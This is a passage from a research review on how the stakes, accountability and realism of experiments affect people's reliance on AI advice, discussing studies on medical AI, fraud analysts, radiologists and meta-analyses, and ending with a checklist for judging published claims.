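|---|---|---|---|
| Filiz and colleagues, six services | Chose the program or the experts | 40 cents | Chose the program less often |
| Filiz and colleagues, one company | Chose the program or the consultant | 10 cents | Chose the program less often, if they studied business |
| Saragih and Morrison | Rated their likelihood of taking the algorithm's advice | None | More willing to take the advice |

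The size of the algorithm's advantage may explain part of the disagreement. If people examine track records more closely when a decision is serious, a far better record could persuade them to rely on the algorithm, while a ten-point lead may not outweigh their wish to have a person in charge.

The choice of settings could also matter. Saragih and Morrison's everyday decisions included films and restaurants, matters of taste on which people may doubt an algorithm. Filiz and colleagues' trivial services included weather forecasts, which people expect from a computer. Each choice favours the result that the researchers found. (Against this, three quarters of the students let the program arrange dates, which is surely a matter of taste.)

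Saragih and Morrison's participants gave a rating instead of making a paid choice. A person risks nothing by saying they would follow the adviser with the better record in a bush fire, and the answer sounds sensible.

Filiz and colleagues mention two earlier studies that used written scenarios and whose findings also conflict. Castelo, Bos and Lehmann found that people's distrust of algorithms depended on the task. Renier, Schmid Mast and Bekbergenova varied how badly an algorithm's error affected someone, for example by wrongly denying them a job or a loan, and found that it made no difference.

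### Medical advice and the cost of each mistake

The harm from following wrong advice may affect people's reliance on AI more than how serious the situation sounds. Gaczek, Pozharliev and colleagues (2023), in *Overcoming Consumer Resistance to AI in General Health Care*, found that people's reluctance to follow a medical recommendation from an AI rather than a human was greater when the diagnosis was good news than when it was worrying. If people avoided AI whenever the stakes were high, the result should have been the reverse. But someone who wrongly believes an all-clear may leave an illness untreated, while someone who wrongly believes a warning probably makes an unnecessary visit to the doctor. Gaczek and colleagues explain the result by how trustworthy people find the diagnosis, which is consistent with this reading but doesn't prove it. An experimenter who describes a medical decision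 should therefore specify the harm from a false alarm and from a missed illness separately, and check which mistake the AI tends to make.

Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019), in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, report that people are reluctant to use medical AI "in real and hypothetical choices". The real choice appears to be Study 1, which measured whether people used a health service. In Study 2, people stated how much they would pay to switch between a human and an AI provider. In Studies 3A to 3C, they rated their preference between two providers. In Study 4, they chose from sets of three that differed in price, accuracy and whether the provider was human. The paper's evidence of resistance therefore comes mostly from what people said about providers described to them.

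*Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider* (Pezzo and Beckstead, 2020) argues that even these answers show less resistance than the original paper claimed. In Studies 3A to 3C, people on average preferred an AI to a human with a worse record in all six comparisons. They rated their preference from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning indifference and higher ratings favoring the AI. When the AI's record was slightly better, the average rating was 4.6 for skin cancer screening, 4.8 for emergency triage and 5.3 for surgery. When its record was much better, the averages were 6.0, 5.5 and 5.5.

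Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2020) reply in *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision* that they never claimed people always refuse AI. People preferred a better AI, but less strongly than they preferred a human who was better by the same margin. Both descriptions fit the data. Asking people to choose between a human and an AI therefore gives experimenters a different impression than comparing how strongly people prefer each.

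In Study 4, whether the provider was human mattered most, accuracy mattered almost as much, and cost mattered much less, although prices ranged from $20 to $60. This ranking might change if people had to pay. Preferences varied a lot. The average weight on a robotic provider was −29.8, with a standard deviation of 52.2, so if the weights were normally distributed, more than a quarter of people would have preferred the robot.

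### Physical danger

Experimenters can use virtual reality to frighten people without putting them in serious danger. *Manipulating situational risk in human-automation research* tests one such method, in which people work at different virtual heights and fall if they make a mistake, and reports medium to large effects. Hösterey developed this testbed for a doctoral dissertation on trust under risk.

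A participant wearing a headset stands in a capsule beside a tall mast on an imaginary planet and has to walk along a ramp to restart a frozen machine. In some rounds the ramp is half a metre above the ground, and in others it is 70 metres. Some atmospheric conditions destroy the ramp, so the participant has to check instruments, diagnose the condition and apply the right protective coating before stepping out. If the diagnosis is wrong, the ramp starts to crack. A participant who doesn't get back in time falls for a second and a half, and the picture turns white before they reach the ground.

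The first experiment on trust in this testbed had 65 participants. An automated aid narrowed down the possible diagnoses for some of them and named the exact diagnosis for the others. People in the second group could skip the instruments, although the experimenters had told them to always verify the aid. They checked fewer readings as the session went on, but the decline was much smaller at 70 metres than at half a metre. At 70 metres they also checked more readings and took 42.6 seconds per round instead of 38.7.

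Danger reduced the difference between the groups but did not remove it. People who received an exact diagnosis checked less than those who received a partial one, by 0.94 standard deviations near the ground and 0.69 high up. Hösterey concludes that risk weakened the effect of automation on behaviour but left reported trust unchanged. Onnasch, in *To (Dis)agree with Automation*, also found that people monitored automation more at 70 metres than at half a metre.

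These results are better evidence about effort than about overreliance. The aid in the first experiment was always right, so extra checking could not catch a mistake. The researchers also excluded three people who never checked any reading. Those three had ignored their instructions, but people who trust an aid completely are the most important ones to include in a study of overreliance.

Participants also alternated between the two heights in blocks, and mixing stakes like this probably exaggerates the effect, as with the 1-cent and 5-cent items in the memory experiment. Their fear also faded. They rated the high ramp as less risky at the end of the experiment than at the beginning, and a pilot or a surgeon has years to get used to danger.

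The dissertation's third study tested whether reported trust explains why people behave differently with more and less reliable aids. Only a single-question measure of trust did so, and only under risk. Chancey and colleagues (2017) found something similar without virtual reality. Reported trust explained how closely people followed the automation only among participants who were told that doing badly would lengthen the session without extra pay. A trust questionnaire may therefore reveal little about reliance in an experiment where nothing is at stake.

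The threat of a longer session is an inexpensive way to give participants a consequence they care about. For someone who values their time at £9 an hour, 20 extra minutes cost £3, much more than the bonuses in many online studies. But experimenters would have to carry out the threat, and participants who enjoy the task may not mind staying longer.

Simulated danger doesn't guarantee that an experiment will work. In *red or blue door exploring the behavioural consequences of trust* (2024), 75 people searched a virtual maze in a simulated military operation and could follow or ignore the advice of an autonomous drone. So few followed it that the researchers had to give up their planned analyses. An experiment on reliance needs some people who follow the advice and some who don't, and a pilot with a handful of people could have revealed the problem.

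Experimenters can also stage an emergency in a real building, as Robinette and colleagues (2016) did to study whether people would follow a robot during an evacuation. Participants who believe in the emergency feel something closer to real fear than people in virtual reality, who can take off the headset, but the researchers have to mislead them and explain afterwards. In all these methods the apparent danger is to the participant, which is closer to the situation of a pilot than to that of a judge, who is safe whichever way the decision goes.

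### Having to answer for the decision

Judges and managers often expect someone to review their decisions. Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla (2023), in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, tried to create this pressure in an experiment with 410 Mechanical Turk workers. The workers imagined owning a house and estimated its value from photographs, a description and the prices of similar houses. Half were deciding whether to sell it, and the other half were reporting its value on an application for a small business loan, where a loan officer might question the figure.

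After workers estimated a property's sale price, they saw a second estimate from either a website's algorithm or a human estate agent. Some also read that 90 percent of the adviser's valuations came within $5,000 of the sale price. The second estimate was always 6 percent below the worker's first, and workers could then revise their own.

Among workers who did not know the algorithm's accuracy, those deciding whether to sell gave its advice a weight of 0.53, and those applying for a loan gave it 0.72. If a worker first estimated $300,000, the algorithm's estimate would be $282,000, and the worker's final estimate would be about $290,500 when deciding whether to sell and $287,000 when applying for a loan. Aghazadeh and colleagues had not predicted this difference. They suggest that people expect algorithms to be objective, and prefer an objective adviser when others will judge their estimate.

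Aghazadeh and colleagues had predicted that the accuracy figure would help the human adviser more than the algorithm when people had to report a value. On the loan application, it raised the weight of the human adviser's advice from 0.58 to 0.79 but left the algorithm's at about 0.7. The evidence is weaker than it looks because the p-values for their main tests are one-tailed. The key comparison, which involves all three features of the experiment, has a one-tailed p-value of 0.02, but just under 0.05 on the usual two-tailed test.

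It is also hard to attribute the difference to accountability. Nobody reviewed the figures, and workers earned $1 whatever they wrote. Workers rated how concerned they were about justifying the advice to others on a scale from 1 to 7, and the average was 3.8 in the loan group and 3.4 in the sale group. Someone selling a house also has a good reason to resist low advice, since asking too much at first may do little harm, whereas an inflated figure on a loan application could get the applicant into trouble. The two stories therefore differed in the consequences of overestimating the price as well as in whether anyone would check it.

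Because the advice depended on the worker's own guess, it carried no information about the house. The same supposedly accurate algorithm would give figures $94,000 apart to a worker who guessed $300,000 and one who guessed $400,000. The design keeps the distance between estimate and advice constant, which is useful because people tend to discount advice that is far from their own opinion. But it can't show whether pressure to justify a figure makes people use advice better.

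In a second experiment, 101 workers valuing a house for a loan application chose between the algorithm and the human agent. The goal was an accurate estimate for some workers and an objective one for others. Sixty-three percent of those aiming for accuracy chose the agent, but 54 percent of those aiming for objectivity chose the algorithm. On average, the workers thought people were more prone to bias and algorithms more prone to error.

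This suggests that people who must answer for a decision may pick the adviser that is easiest to defend, even if they suspect it is less accurate. It fits McLaughlin and Spiess's model of blame and the finding that auditors relied more on a decision aid when a lawsuit was likely. But the direction of the effect depends on the audience. Aghazadeh and colleagues cite a study by Wilks (2002) in which auditors who knew their supervisor's view tended to produce evidence that agreed with it. A participant who expects a reviewer hostile to AI could well lean towards the human adviser.

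Experimenters can create real accountability at little cost by telling participants in advance that they will explain two of their decisions to a member of the research team, and then holding the conversations. The team member should not reveal any opinion of the AI beforehand. A comparison group should have a similar conversation about something unrelated, so that the groups differ only in whether they have to justify their choices. Online workers can write or record their explanations, but they need good reason to believe that someone will read or listen to them.

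### When a story is good enough

A described consequence is a reasonable substitute for a real one when people in real life would also respond to a description. A patient choosing between an AI service and a doctor, or a manager choosing software, often decides from a leaflet or a presentation, before anything has gone wrong. Written scenarios can reproduce that decision and show which features of the description affect it. They are much less useful for predicting how carefully someone will check the AI's hundredth answer, because a participant can read that a patient might die and still hurry through the case.

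Telling people that a task serves a purpose can change how hard they work. Filiz and colleagues describe an experiment by Muraven and Slessareva (2003), who told some participants that their answers would help research on Alzheimer's disease. These participants did better on an effortful task than those who were not told this. They had no direct stake in the research, but they believed their work had a use outside the laboratory. Experimenters can honestly give participants such a reason to work hard by having them label data that a charity or a hospital will actually use.

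People are more likely to say what they think they ought to say when one answer sounds more responsible and giving it has no consequences for them. "I would want a person to decide" sounds responsible in almost any grave situation. The experimenter can also signal which answer matters. In the first experiment by Filiz and colleagues, students rated the gravity of the service before choosing. In the later one, they first had to answer a question about what a bad decision would do to the company. Both steps ensured that students had noticed the stakes, but may also have suggested that the stakes should influence their choice.

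Choosing the human cost their students only 10 or 40 cents on average. Someone who feels uneasy about letting a program decide a company's future can avoid that feeling for 10 cents. An experimenter could test this by offering €20 for success instead of €1, so that choosing the consultant costs €2 on average. If the difference between the two stories disappears, it probably reflected a wish to look responsible that wasn't worth €2 to the students. If it remains, students may doubt that the 70 percent applies when the company's survival is at stake. Filiz and colleagues expect that doubling the €4 prize in the first experiment would make little difference, but leave the question to future research.

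Another test is to ask a separate group, who don't make the choice themselves, what a responsible manager should choose. If their answers shift with the stakes by about as much as the first group's choices did, researchers can't tell from the experiment whether those choices reflect a preference or a social rule.

Measuring behaviour can also reveal effects that a questionnaire would miss. At 70 metres, people reported the same trust in the aid as at half a metre but checked it more. In Johnson's X-ray experiment, response times changed but ratings of importance didn't. An experimenter who can afford only a story should therefore change nothing except the consequence, and record how people work as well as what they say.

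## What a low-stakes crowd study can and cannot establish

Most experiments on reliance use token or hypothetical stakes, so anyone who applies their results to a bank or a court has to guess what would change if the decisions mattered. The guess is safer for some kinds of claims than for others. A claim can be about a level ("People follow wrong advice 40 percent of the time"), a difference between two conditions ("Explanations reduce overreliance"), or a mechanism ("People defer to AI because checking takes effort"). One paper often makes all three kinds of claims, but its evidence may support only one.

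### Levels, differences and mechanisms

A level measured in one study, such as how often people accept wrong advice, carries over to another setting only if everything that affects it stays the same or the changes cancel out. In the cost-benefit model, how often people accept wrong advice depends on the stake, the effort of checking, the AI's accuracy and the person's own accuracy. A crowd study usually differs from a workplace on all four. Levels can change even between very similar studies. Marcoccia and colleagues asked the same six film questions in five experiments, and the share of questions declined by people with no AI and no money at stake ranged from 17 to 44 percent across the experiments. The lowest figure came from the experiment that also asked people to rate their confidence.

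A difference between two conditions will hold at higher stakes if the stakes change behaviour by about the same amount in both. Suppose 100 people receive a wrong recommendation with a few pence at stake, and 60 accept it. A warning about the AI's typical mistakes lowers that to 45. At a stake of £20, 20 of the people who would have accepted the recommendation check it for themselves and reject it. If the warning persuades a different 15 people, 40 accept the recommendation without the warning and 25 with it. Acceptance is 20 points lower in both conditions, and the warning still prevents 15 errors. If the 20 include all 15 people the warning would have persuaded, 40 accept the recommendation in either condition, so the warning prevents no errors.

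In Marcoccia and colleagues' data, some effects of access to AI were about the same with money at stake, and others were smaller. In Study 3, access to AI lowered the share of declined questions by 30 percentage points without money at stake and by 33 points with it. It lowered accuracy by 17 points without money and by 11 with it, a statistically significant difference. In Study 2, access to AI raised people's confidence by 46 points out of 100 without money and by 36 with it. The stake was only 10 cents a question, so these results can't show which differences would remain at a stake of £20.

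Even the stable result depends on how one expresses it. In Study 3, people without AI declined roughly 16 times as often as people with AI when no money was at stake, but only about five times as often when money was at stake. A claim that AI cuts some behaviour by a given proportion is therefore best read alongside the original percentages.

The difference between two AI designs can also reverse as stakes rise. Suppose an AI gives its answer either alone or with a page of evidence that takes 20 seconds to read. At either level of stakes, people who read the evidence accept 10 percent of wrong answers, and people who skip it accept 60 percent because the page makes the AI look thorough. People who get only the answer accept 50 percent of wrong answers at token stakes and 40 percent at high stakes, when they think harder. The page therefore increases acceptance of wrong answers if fewer than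 20 percent of people read it at token stakes, and reduces it if more than 40 percent read it at high stakes.

| | Accept a wrong answer given alone | Accept a wrong answer given with evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Token stakes, 10% read the evidence | 50% | 55% |
| High stakes, 80% read the evidence | 40% | 20% |

A crowd study with very low stakes would find that evidence slightly increases overreliance, even though it would halve overreliance among people with a reason to read it. This reversal is most likely when one condition takes more effort to use than the other, as in most comparisons between AI with and without explanations.

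A finding about why people rely on AI can hold at higher stakes even when the measured levels and differences in reliance don't, because it can explain why they change. For example, if people defer to AI to save effort, they should defer less when the stakes are higher. But evidence for a mechanism is strong only if the researchers varied the supposed cause. In the low-stakes group of Johnson's X-ray experiment, people who took longer resisted wrong advice more often, but they were also less likely to adopt the AI's answer when it was right and they had been wrong (an odds ratio of 0.58 for each standard deviation of extra time). They may have taken longer because they already disagreed with the AI, so the extra time may not have caused them to reject its advice.

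A crowd study that varies effort can show that the wish to save effort is enough to make people defer to an AI, but not that it is the main reason an official defers, since fear of blame or an impatient manager may matter more.

### When a simpler task gives a different verdict

Researchers often simplify the task as well as the stakes. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested how simplifying the task affects a comparison between two kinds of explanation. A simulated AI, which was right 75 percent of the time, judged whether fat made up at least a certain share of the nutrients on a plate of food. It explained its judgment either by showing four similar plates or by listing the main ingredients it recognized.

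In the proxy task, 183 Mechanical Turk workers saw the true fat content of 24 plates and predicted what the AI would decide. In the real task, another 102 workers judged the fat content themselves. Some had no help, some saw only the AI's recommendation, and 65 saw the recommendation with explanations, half of which were examples and half ingredient lists.

| | Proxy task | Real task |
|---|---|---|
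| Trusted the AI more with | Examples (58% of people) | Ingredient lists (65%) |
| Preferred | Examples (62%) | Ingredient lists (63%) |
| Right overall | 64% with either | No significant difference |
| Right when the AI was wrong | 40% with examples, 41% with lists | 63% with examples, 48% with lists |

People's preferences reversed between the two tasks. The proxy task also didn't show the most useful difference, that examples helped people notice the AI's mistakes. A designer who followed preferences in the real task would have picked the less helpful explanation, and following them in the proxy task would have led to the more helpful one only by luck. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost identical designs and report the same main results.

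Buçinca and colleagues' explanation is that the proxy task forces people to study the explanations, while people making a decision can ignore them. A follow-up study supports this. Eleven people, mostly graduate students, did the real task while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the examples, as most people had in the proxy task. The researchers suspect that talking made participants think harder about the explanations. If so, higher stakes might change preferences too. But the group was small, and its members differed from crowd workers in other ways besides thinking aloud.

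The experiments did not vary the stakes. Workers earned a flat $2 for the proxy task and a flat $5 for the real one, so nobody earned more for being right. The experiments are evidence that a study can compare two designs fairly and still reach the wrong conclusion because it asks people to do something other than the real task, which is also a risk in studies that pay well.

### Fraud analysts and two kinds of accuracy

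A study that uses professionals can still give misleading results if other parts of the experiment are unrealistic. Two studies tested the same three fraud analysts, who review an online shop's orders when a model scores them as neither clearly safe nor clearly fraudulent. In *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), Jesus and colleagues found that explanations of the model's score improved the analysts' accuracy. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (2022), Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues made the study more like the analysts' normal work and found no benefit from the explanations.

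The earlier study had selected orders so that half were fraudulent. Amarasinghe and colleagues restored the real rate of 15 percent and let analysts pass doubtful orders to a senior colleague, as they would at work. They also measured lost revenue, because the two kinds of mistake cost the shop different amounts. They estimated that approving a fraudulent $100 order costs the shop $300, counting penalties and the risk of attracting more fraud, and that blocking a genuine $100 order costs it $80, because the customer may pay another way or come back later.

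| What the analysts saw | Average seconds per order | Right decisions | Possible revenue lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order details | 79 | 77% | 9.5% |
| Details and the model's score | 51 | 82% | 8.9% |
| The same, plus one of three standard explanations | 58–67 | 81–83% | 9.7–11.6% |
| The same, plus an explanation built from random features | 56 | 83% | 9.0% |

The score made analysts faster, and the standard explanations slowed them down again without improving their decisions. But analysts felt better informed, and were sure of their decision up to 36 percent of the time with an explanation, compared with 24 percent with the score alone.

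Accuracy was also a poor measure here, as the revenue column shows. An analyst who approved every order would have been right 85 percent of the time, which is higher than any accuracy in the table. The model's score raised accuracy by almost six points, mostly by stopping analysts from blocking genuine orders. That is the cheaper mistake, so the gain in revenue was small and not significant.

Amarasinghe and colleagues changed so many things at once that we can't tell which change altered the conclusion. The conditions also ran in sequence, with the order details first and the explanations last, so the analysts had more practice by the time they saw explanations. The finding of "no benefit" is also weak for fraudulent orders, which matter most, because the 500 orders in each condition include only about 75 frauds. Analysts caught 49 percent of the frauds with the score alone and 38 to 41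 percent with the standard explanations. That gap could be due to chance, but the explanations could also have done real and expensive harm.

The second study was closer to the analysts' job, but its stakes were still not real. The analysts said they treated the orders as they would a client's, but these were past orders and no shop lost money from a mistake.

### What the meta-analyses compared

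A meta-analysis pools many experiments, so it could in principle show whether results from well-paid participants or professionals differ from the rest. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better, the human alone or the AI alone.

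Vaccaro and colleagues tested whether expertise changed the second result and found the same estimate, −0.23, for experts and non-experts. The estimate was −0.29 for crowd workers and −0.14 for other participants, but the difference was not significant. They didn't record how studies paid participants or whether decisions had real consequences, so their results can't show whether either matters. They mention differing incentives as a source of noise and propose that researchers agree on standard payment schemes.

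The expertise result only weakly supports using crowd workers in place of professionals. The estimates are imprecise, with intervals that run from about zero to between −0.4 and −0.5. Experts and crowd workers also mostly do different tasks in different experiments, so differences between the tasks could hide a real effect of expertise. And the measure is accuracy, which can stay the same while the balance of overreliance and underreliance changes.

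The effect of combining human and AI depended on which was better alone. When the human was better, the combination beat the human by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment by Cabrera, Perer and Hong, who used the same interface and an AI with 73 percent accuracy for several tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people were right 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with the AI, which was still below the AI's own 73 percent. On photographs of birds, people were right 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with the AI. Anything that changes which is better alone, including stakes high enough to make people try harder, could therefore turn a loss into a gain.

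*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), by Qin and colleagues, is a meta-analysis of studies that compare people's preferences for an AI and for a human. According to a summary by MIT Sloan, it pools more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants, and finds that people prefer AI when they think it is more capable than a human and the task doesn't need to be personalized. Its supplement lists the study features it tested, which include whether the outcome was a behaviour or an attitude and whether participants came from a crowdsourcing platform, but not payment, real consequences or expertise. Measuring behaviour is a poor substitute for real consequences, because choosing an AI adviser for an imaginary illness is a behaviour that carries no risk.

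The supplement shows how much the level of preference for AI can vary between studies. In one version of the analysis, people preferred the AI by an average of 0.20 standard deviations on the tasks that favoured it most. But the range that should contain 80 percent of new studies of such tasks ran from −0.26 to 0.66, so a new study could easily find a preference for humans. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled 440 estimates from consumer research and found a small average preference against AI of 0.21 standard deviations. They argue that consumers' resistance is "often an artifact of how researchers study it".

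### What else changes outside the laboratory

People who make consequential decisions usually differ from crowd workers in several other ways, and some of these differences could offset the effect of the stakes.

| | Typical crowd study | Professional work |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | A short tutorial | Years of training |
| Time per case | Under a minute, at the participant's own pace | Set by the workload |
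| Exposure to the AI | A few dozen cases in one sitting | Thousands of cases over months |
| AI errors | A quarter of cases or more | Often rare |
| Feedback | None, or only during practice | Late and incomplete |

A minute of checking takes up time worth ten times as much for a professional on £90 an hour as for a crowd worker on £9 an hour, so the stake must be ten times higher to make checking equally worthwhile. An employer who raises the stakes and the workload together may see no change in how often staff check the AI.

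The fraud analysts worked significantly faster with random explanations, which they saw near the end, than with one of the standard kinds, which they saw first. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the analysts had by then become better at ignoring explanations that didn't help them. A crowd worker who sees 24 cases has little chance to learn this, so a short study may exaggerate the effect of any new feature, good or bad.

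Feedback at work is often one-sided. If an analyst approves a fraudulent order, the card's owner disputes the charge and the shop finds out. If the analyst blocks a genuine order, the customer may shop elsewhere, and nobody learns of the mistake. With experience, analysts could then become too suspicious, and readier to follow the AI when it advises them to block an order.

### An AI that makes too many mistakes

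Researchers who want to study overreliance need an AI that makes mistakes, so they often use one that is right only about 70 or 75 percent of the time. Johnson's model was right on 90 percent of ordinary test images. For the experiment, he used images in which the creatures' posture varied more, and the model's accuracy fell to 69 percent. At 90 percent, it would have made about four errors on the 40 X-rays instead of 12, and at 98 percent, most participants would have seen one or none.

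Other researchers choose questions that make the AI fail, as Marcoccia and colleagues did in the film experiments. In 2026, AI systems make fewer mistakes on many, but not all, of the tasks people give them than they do on such questions.

The number of mistakes that overreliance causes also depends on how often the AI is wrong. If people follow wrong advice 40 percent of the time, an AI that is wrong on 30 of 100 cases leads them into 12 mistakes, and one that is wrong on two cases leads them into fewer than one on average. If they checked the better AI less and followed it every time, their overreliance rate would rise to 100 percent, but they would make only two mistakes. Whether that is an improvement over 12 depends on how serious the mistakes are.

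### Judging a published claim

A reader can check how far a result is likely to carry over in six steps.

1. Decide whether the claim is a level, a difference or a mechanism. Don't apply a level to another setting unless the people, the task and the AI are close to those in the study.
2. Work out what a participant gained by getting one more case right, and compare it with the effort. Kaur and colleagues offer a reporting template and a public repository for payment schemes, which would make this easier if researchers used them.
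3. Find out whether people or the AI did better alone, both in the study and in the setting of interest. If the order differs, the effect may reverse.
4. For a difference, ask whether one condition took more effort to use. If so, higher stakes could shrink or reverse the difference. For a mechanism, check that the researchers varied the cause.
5. Look up separate results for right and wrong advice, and recalculate the overall effect for an AI with a realistic error rate.
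6. Check that the study counted mistakes in the way that the people who bear them would.

The claim that example-based explanations help people catch an AI's errors rests on a difference between examples and ingredient lists in Buçinca and colleagues' real task. Participants earned a flat fee, with no extra pay for correct answers. Workers were right 46 percent of the time without the AI and 74 percent with its recommendations and explanations. The AI was right 75 percent of the time, so accepting every recommendation would have been slightly more accurate. Participants in the proxy task rated ingredient lists as more mentally demanding than examples, so people with more at stake might get more out of the lists.

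The recalculation changes the result most. Compared with ingredient lists, examples raised accuracy by 15 points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by 3 points when the AI was right. With an AI that is right 75 percent of the time, examples come out ahead by

0.25 × 15 − 0.75 × 3 = 1.5 points

With an AI that is right 95 percent of the time, the same figures put examples behind by

0.95 × 3 − 0.05 × 15 = 2.1 points

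The two kinds of explanation would lead to equally good decisions overall if the AI were about 83 percent accurate. The 3-point loss could easily be due to chance, and both figures might change once people got used to a better AI. So a company that gives its staff an accurate AI can't assume that examples will improve their decisions overall. It would have to try both kinds of explanation with its own staff, unless it only wanted to catch the AI's few remaining errors.

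## Comparing experiments with decisions in medicine and finance

Investors mostly risk their own money, while doctors mostly risk their patients' health. An experimenter can therefore imitate an investment decision more closely by raising the amount of money at stake, but doing the same in a medical task doesn't put a patient's health at risk.

Investors usually risk their own money, while doctors' decisions mostly affect their patients, but there are exceptions. A fund manager risks other people's savings, a patient who acts on a chatbot's advice risks their own health, and a doctor who makes a serious mistake may face a lawsuit. Medical experiments put no patient at risk, but they often recruit practising doctors and show them real images or case notes, which partly makes up for this. Experiments on investing often recruit students.

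### Radiologists paid by the piece

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, had 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays. Most of them worked for companies that read images remotely for US hospitals. The researchers paid these companies a piece rate of $7.50 to $13.00, presumably per case, and the companies also paid the radiologists by the piece. Another 33 radiologists, from a hospital group in Vietnam, took part without pay and did about as well. The radiologists knew that the X-rays came from past patients.

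For each patient, the radiologists reported the probability of several conditions and whether they would recommend treatment or a follow-up. Sometimes they also saw the patient's clinical history, an AI's probability for each condition, or both. The researchers measured accuracy against the pooled opinion of five chest specialists, and by that standard the AI alone was more accurate than 78 percent of the radiologists.

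Seeing the AI's probabilities moved the radiologists' estimates about 18 percent closer to the AI's, which is very roughly a weight of advice of 0.18. Their accuracy didn't improve on average, but it rose when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and fell when the AI's probability was in the middle of the range. Seeing the patient's clinical history did make them more accurate.

Agarwal and colleagues trace the missing gain to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI too little weight relative to their own judgment, and they treated its estimate as independent of theirs, although both came from the same image. Suppose half of the patients with certain symptoms have a disease. A radiologist sees a faint shadow and puts the chance at 60 percent, and the AI's figure, which depends on the same shadow, is also 60 percent. The AI's figure adds no information, so the radiologist should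 stay at 60 percent. Someone who treats the two figures as independent evidence multiplies the odds, 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, and ends up at 69 percent. Paying people more is unlikely to correct a mistake like this, because they don't know they are making it.

The researchers tested whether pay mattered by offering some of the paid radiologists, chosen at random, a chance to win $120. The chance rose with their accuracy, and the researchers set the odds so that about 30 percent of the participants in a pilot would have won. The instructions explained that honest estimates gave the best chance of winning, and the formula was one click away, much as Danz and colleagues recommend.

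Among radiologists who had only the X-ray, the AI's advice moved those without the bonus about 15 percent closer to its estimates and those with the bonus about 24 percent closer. Among those who also had the clinical history, the figures were 15 and 20 percent. The bonus had no detectable effect on accuracy, and radiologists who could earn it didn't spend significantly longer on each case. Greiner and colleagues found the same pattern with apartment prices. The pattern among radiologists could still be due to chance, since a joint test of all the bonus's possible effects on distance from the AI was not significant (p = 0.17).

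The bonus was also small compared with what radiologists earn. Most of these radiologists read 60 cases, so $120 comes to $2 a case even for someone certain to win. At just under three minutes a case, the piece rate is worth between $2.60 and $4.50 a minute, although the company may keep some of it. Spending one more minute on every case would therefore have cost more in lost earnings than the whole bonus. By the break-even reasoning that applies to crowd workers, the bonus was a token stake for these radiologists.

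The bonus also depended on the squared error, so it penalized a missed disease and a false alarm equally. A radiologist diagnosing a real patient would rarely consider the two mistakes equally serious.

### Wrong advice on scans

Agarwal and colleagues let the AI make its own mistakes, whereas other researchers plant them. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists sorted mammograms into the standard categories of suspicion, with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The suggestions for the first ten mammograms were all correct, but the researchers made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

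| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

These drops in accuracy are very large, but they don't equal the rate of overreliance. A radiologist who rated a mammogram correctly after a wrong suggestion must have rejected it, so the inexperienced group followed wrong suggestions at most 80 percent of the time and the very experienced group at most 54 percent. Some radiologists would have chosen a wrong category without any help. Even when the suggestion was correct, radiologists chose a different category about a fifth of the time, so neighbouring categories are evidently easy to confuse.

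*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, warns against applying the figures directly to practice. The AI was simulated, gave ten correct suggestions at the start to make it credible, and was wrong on 30 percent of the test cases.

False AI marks misled only the less experienced radiologists in a smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025). Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, on brain scans with and without AI marks. Where the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the marks and 7 of 30 with them. The count fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers.

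Thirty readings per group probably means three readers, which is weak evidence that experts are immune, and Dratsch and colleagues' results contradict that claim. In both studies, inexperienced readers were the most easily swayed. Dratsch and colleagues found that these readers were especially likely to follow the AI when it suggested a higher category than the correct one. Following such advice might be prudent in a clinic, where a missed cancer is usually worse than a false alarm, but in a study neither mistake harms a patient.

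### Physicians and language models

Since 2024, randomized studies have moved from image software to language models, which suggest a diagnosis in fluent prose. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, a 2024 trial by Goh, Gallo and colleagues, found that physicians who could use a model scored 76 percent on written cases, compared with 74 percent for those with only their usual resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians who worked without it. The physicians with access apparently didn't use much of the good advice available to them, but we can't tell from the scores whether they read it and disagreed, or asked the wrong questions.

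*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial of the effect of incorrect AI advice on physicians' diagnoses. The participants were 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on using large language models and checking their output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult or ignore ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half saw the recommendations unaltered, while the other half saw versions in which the researchers had inserted errors for three of the six cases.

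The physicians who received altered advice scored 73 percent, against 85 percent for the others, and they put the correct diagnosis first in 76 percent of cases instead of 90 percent. If the two groups did equally well on the three cases without errors, the errors lowered the share of correct first choices on the other three by about 28 percentage points, to about 62 percent.

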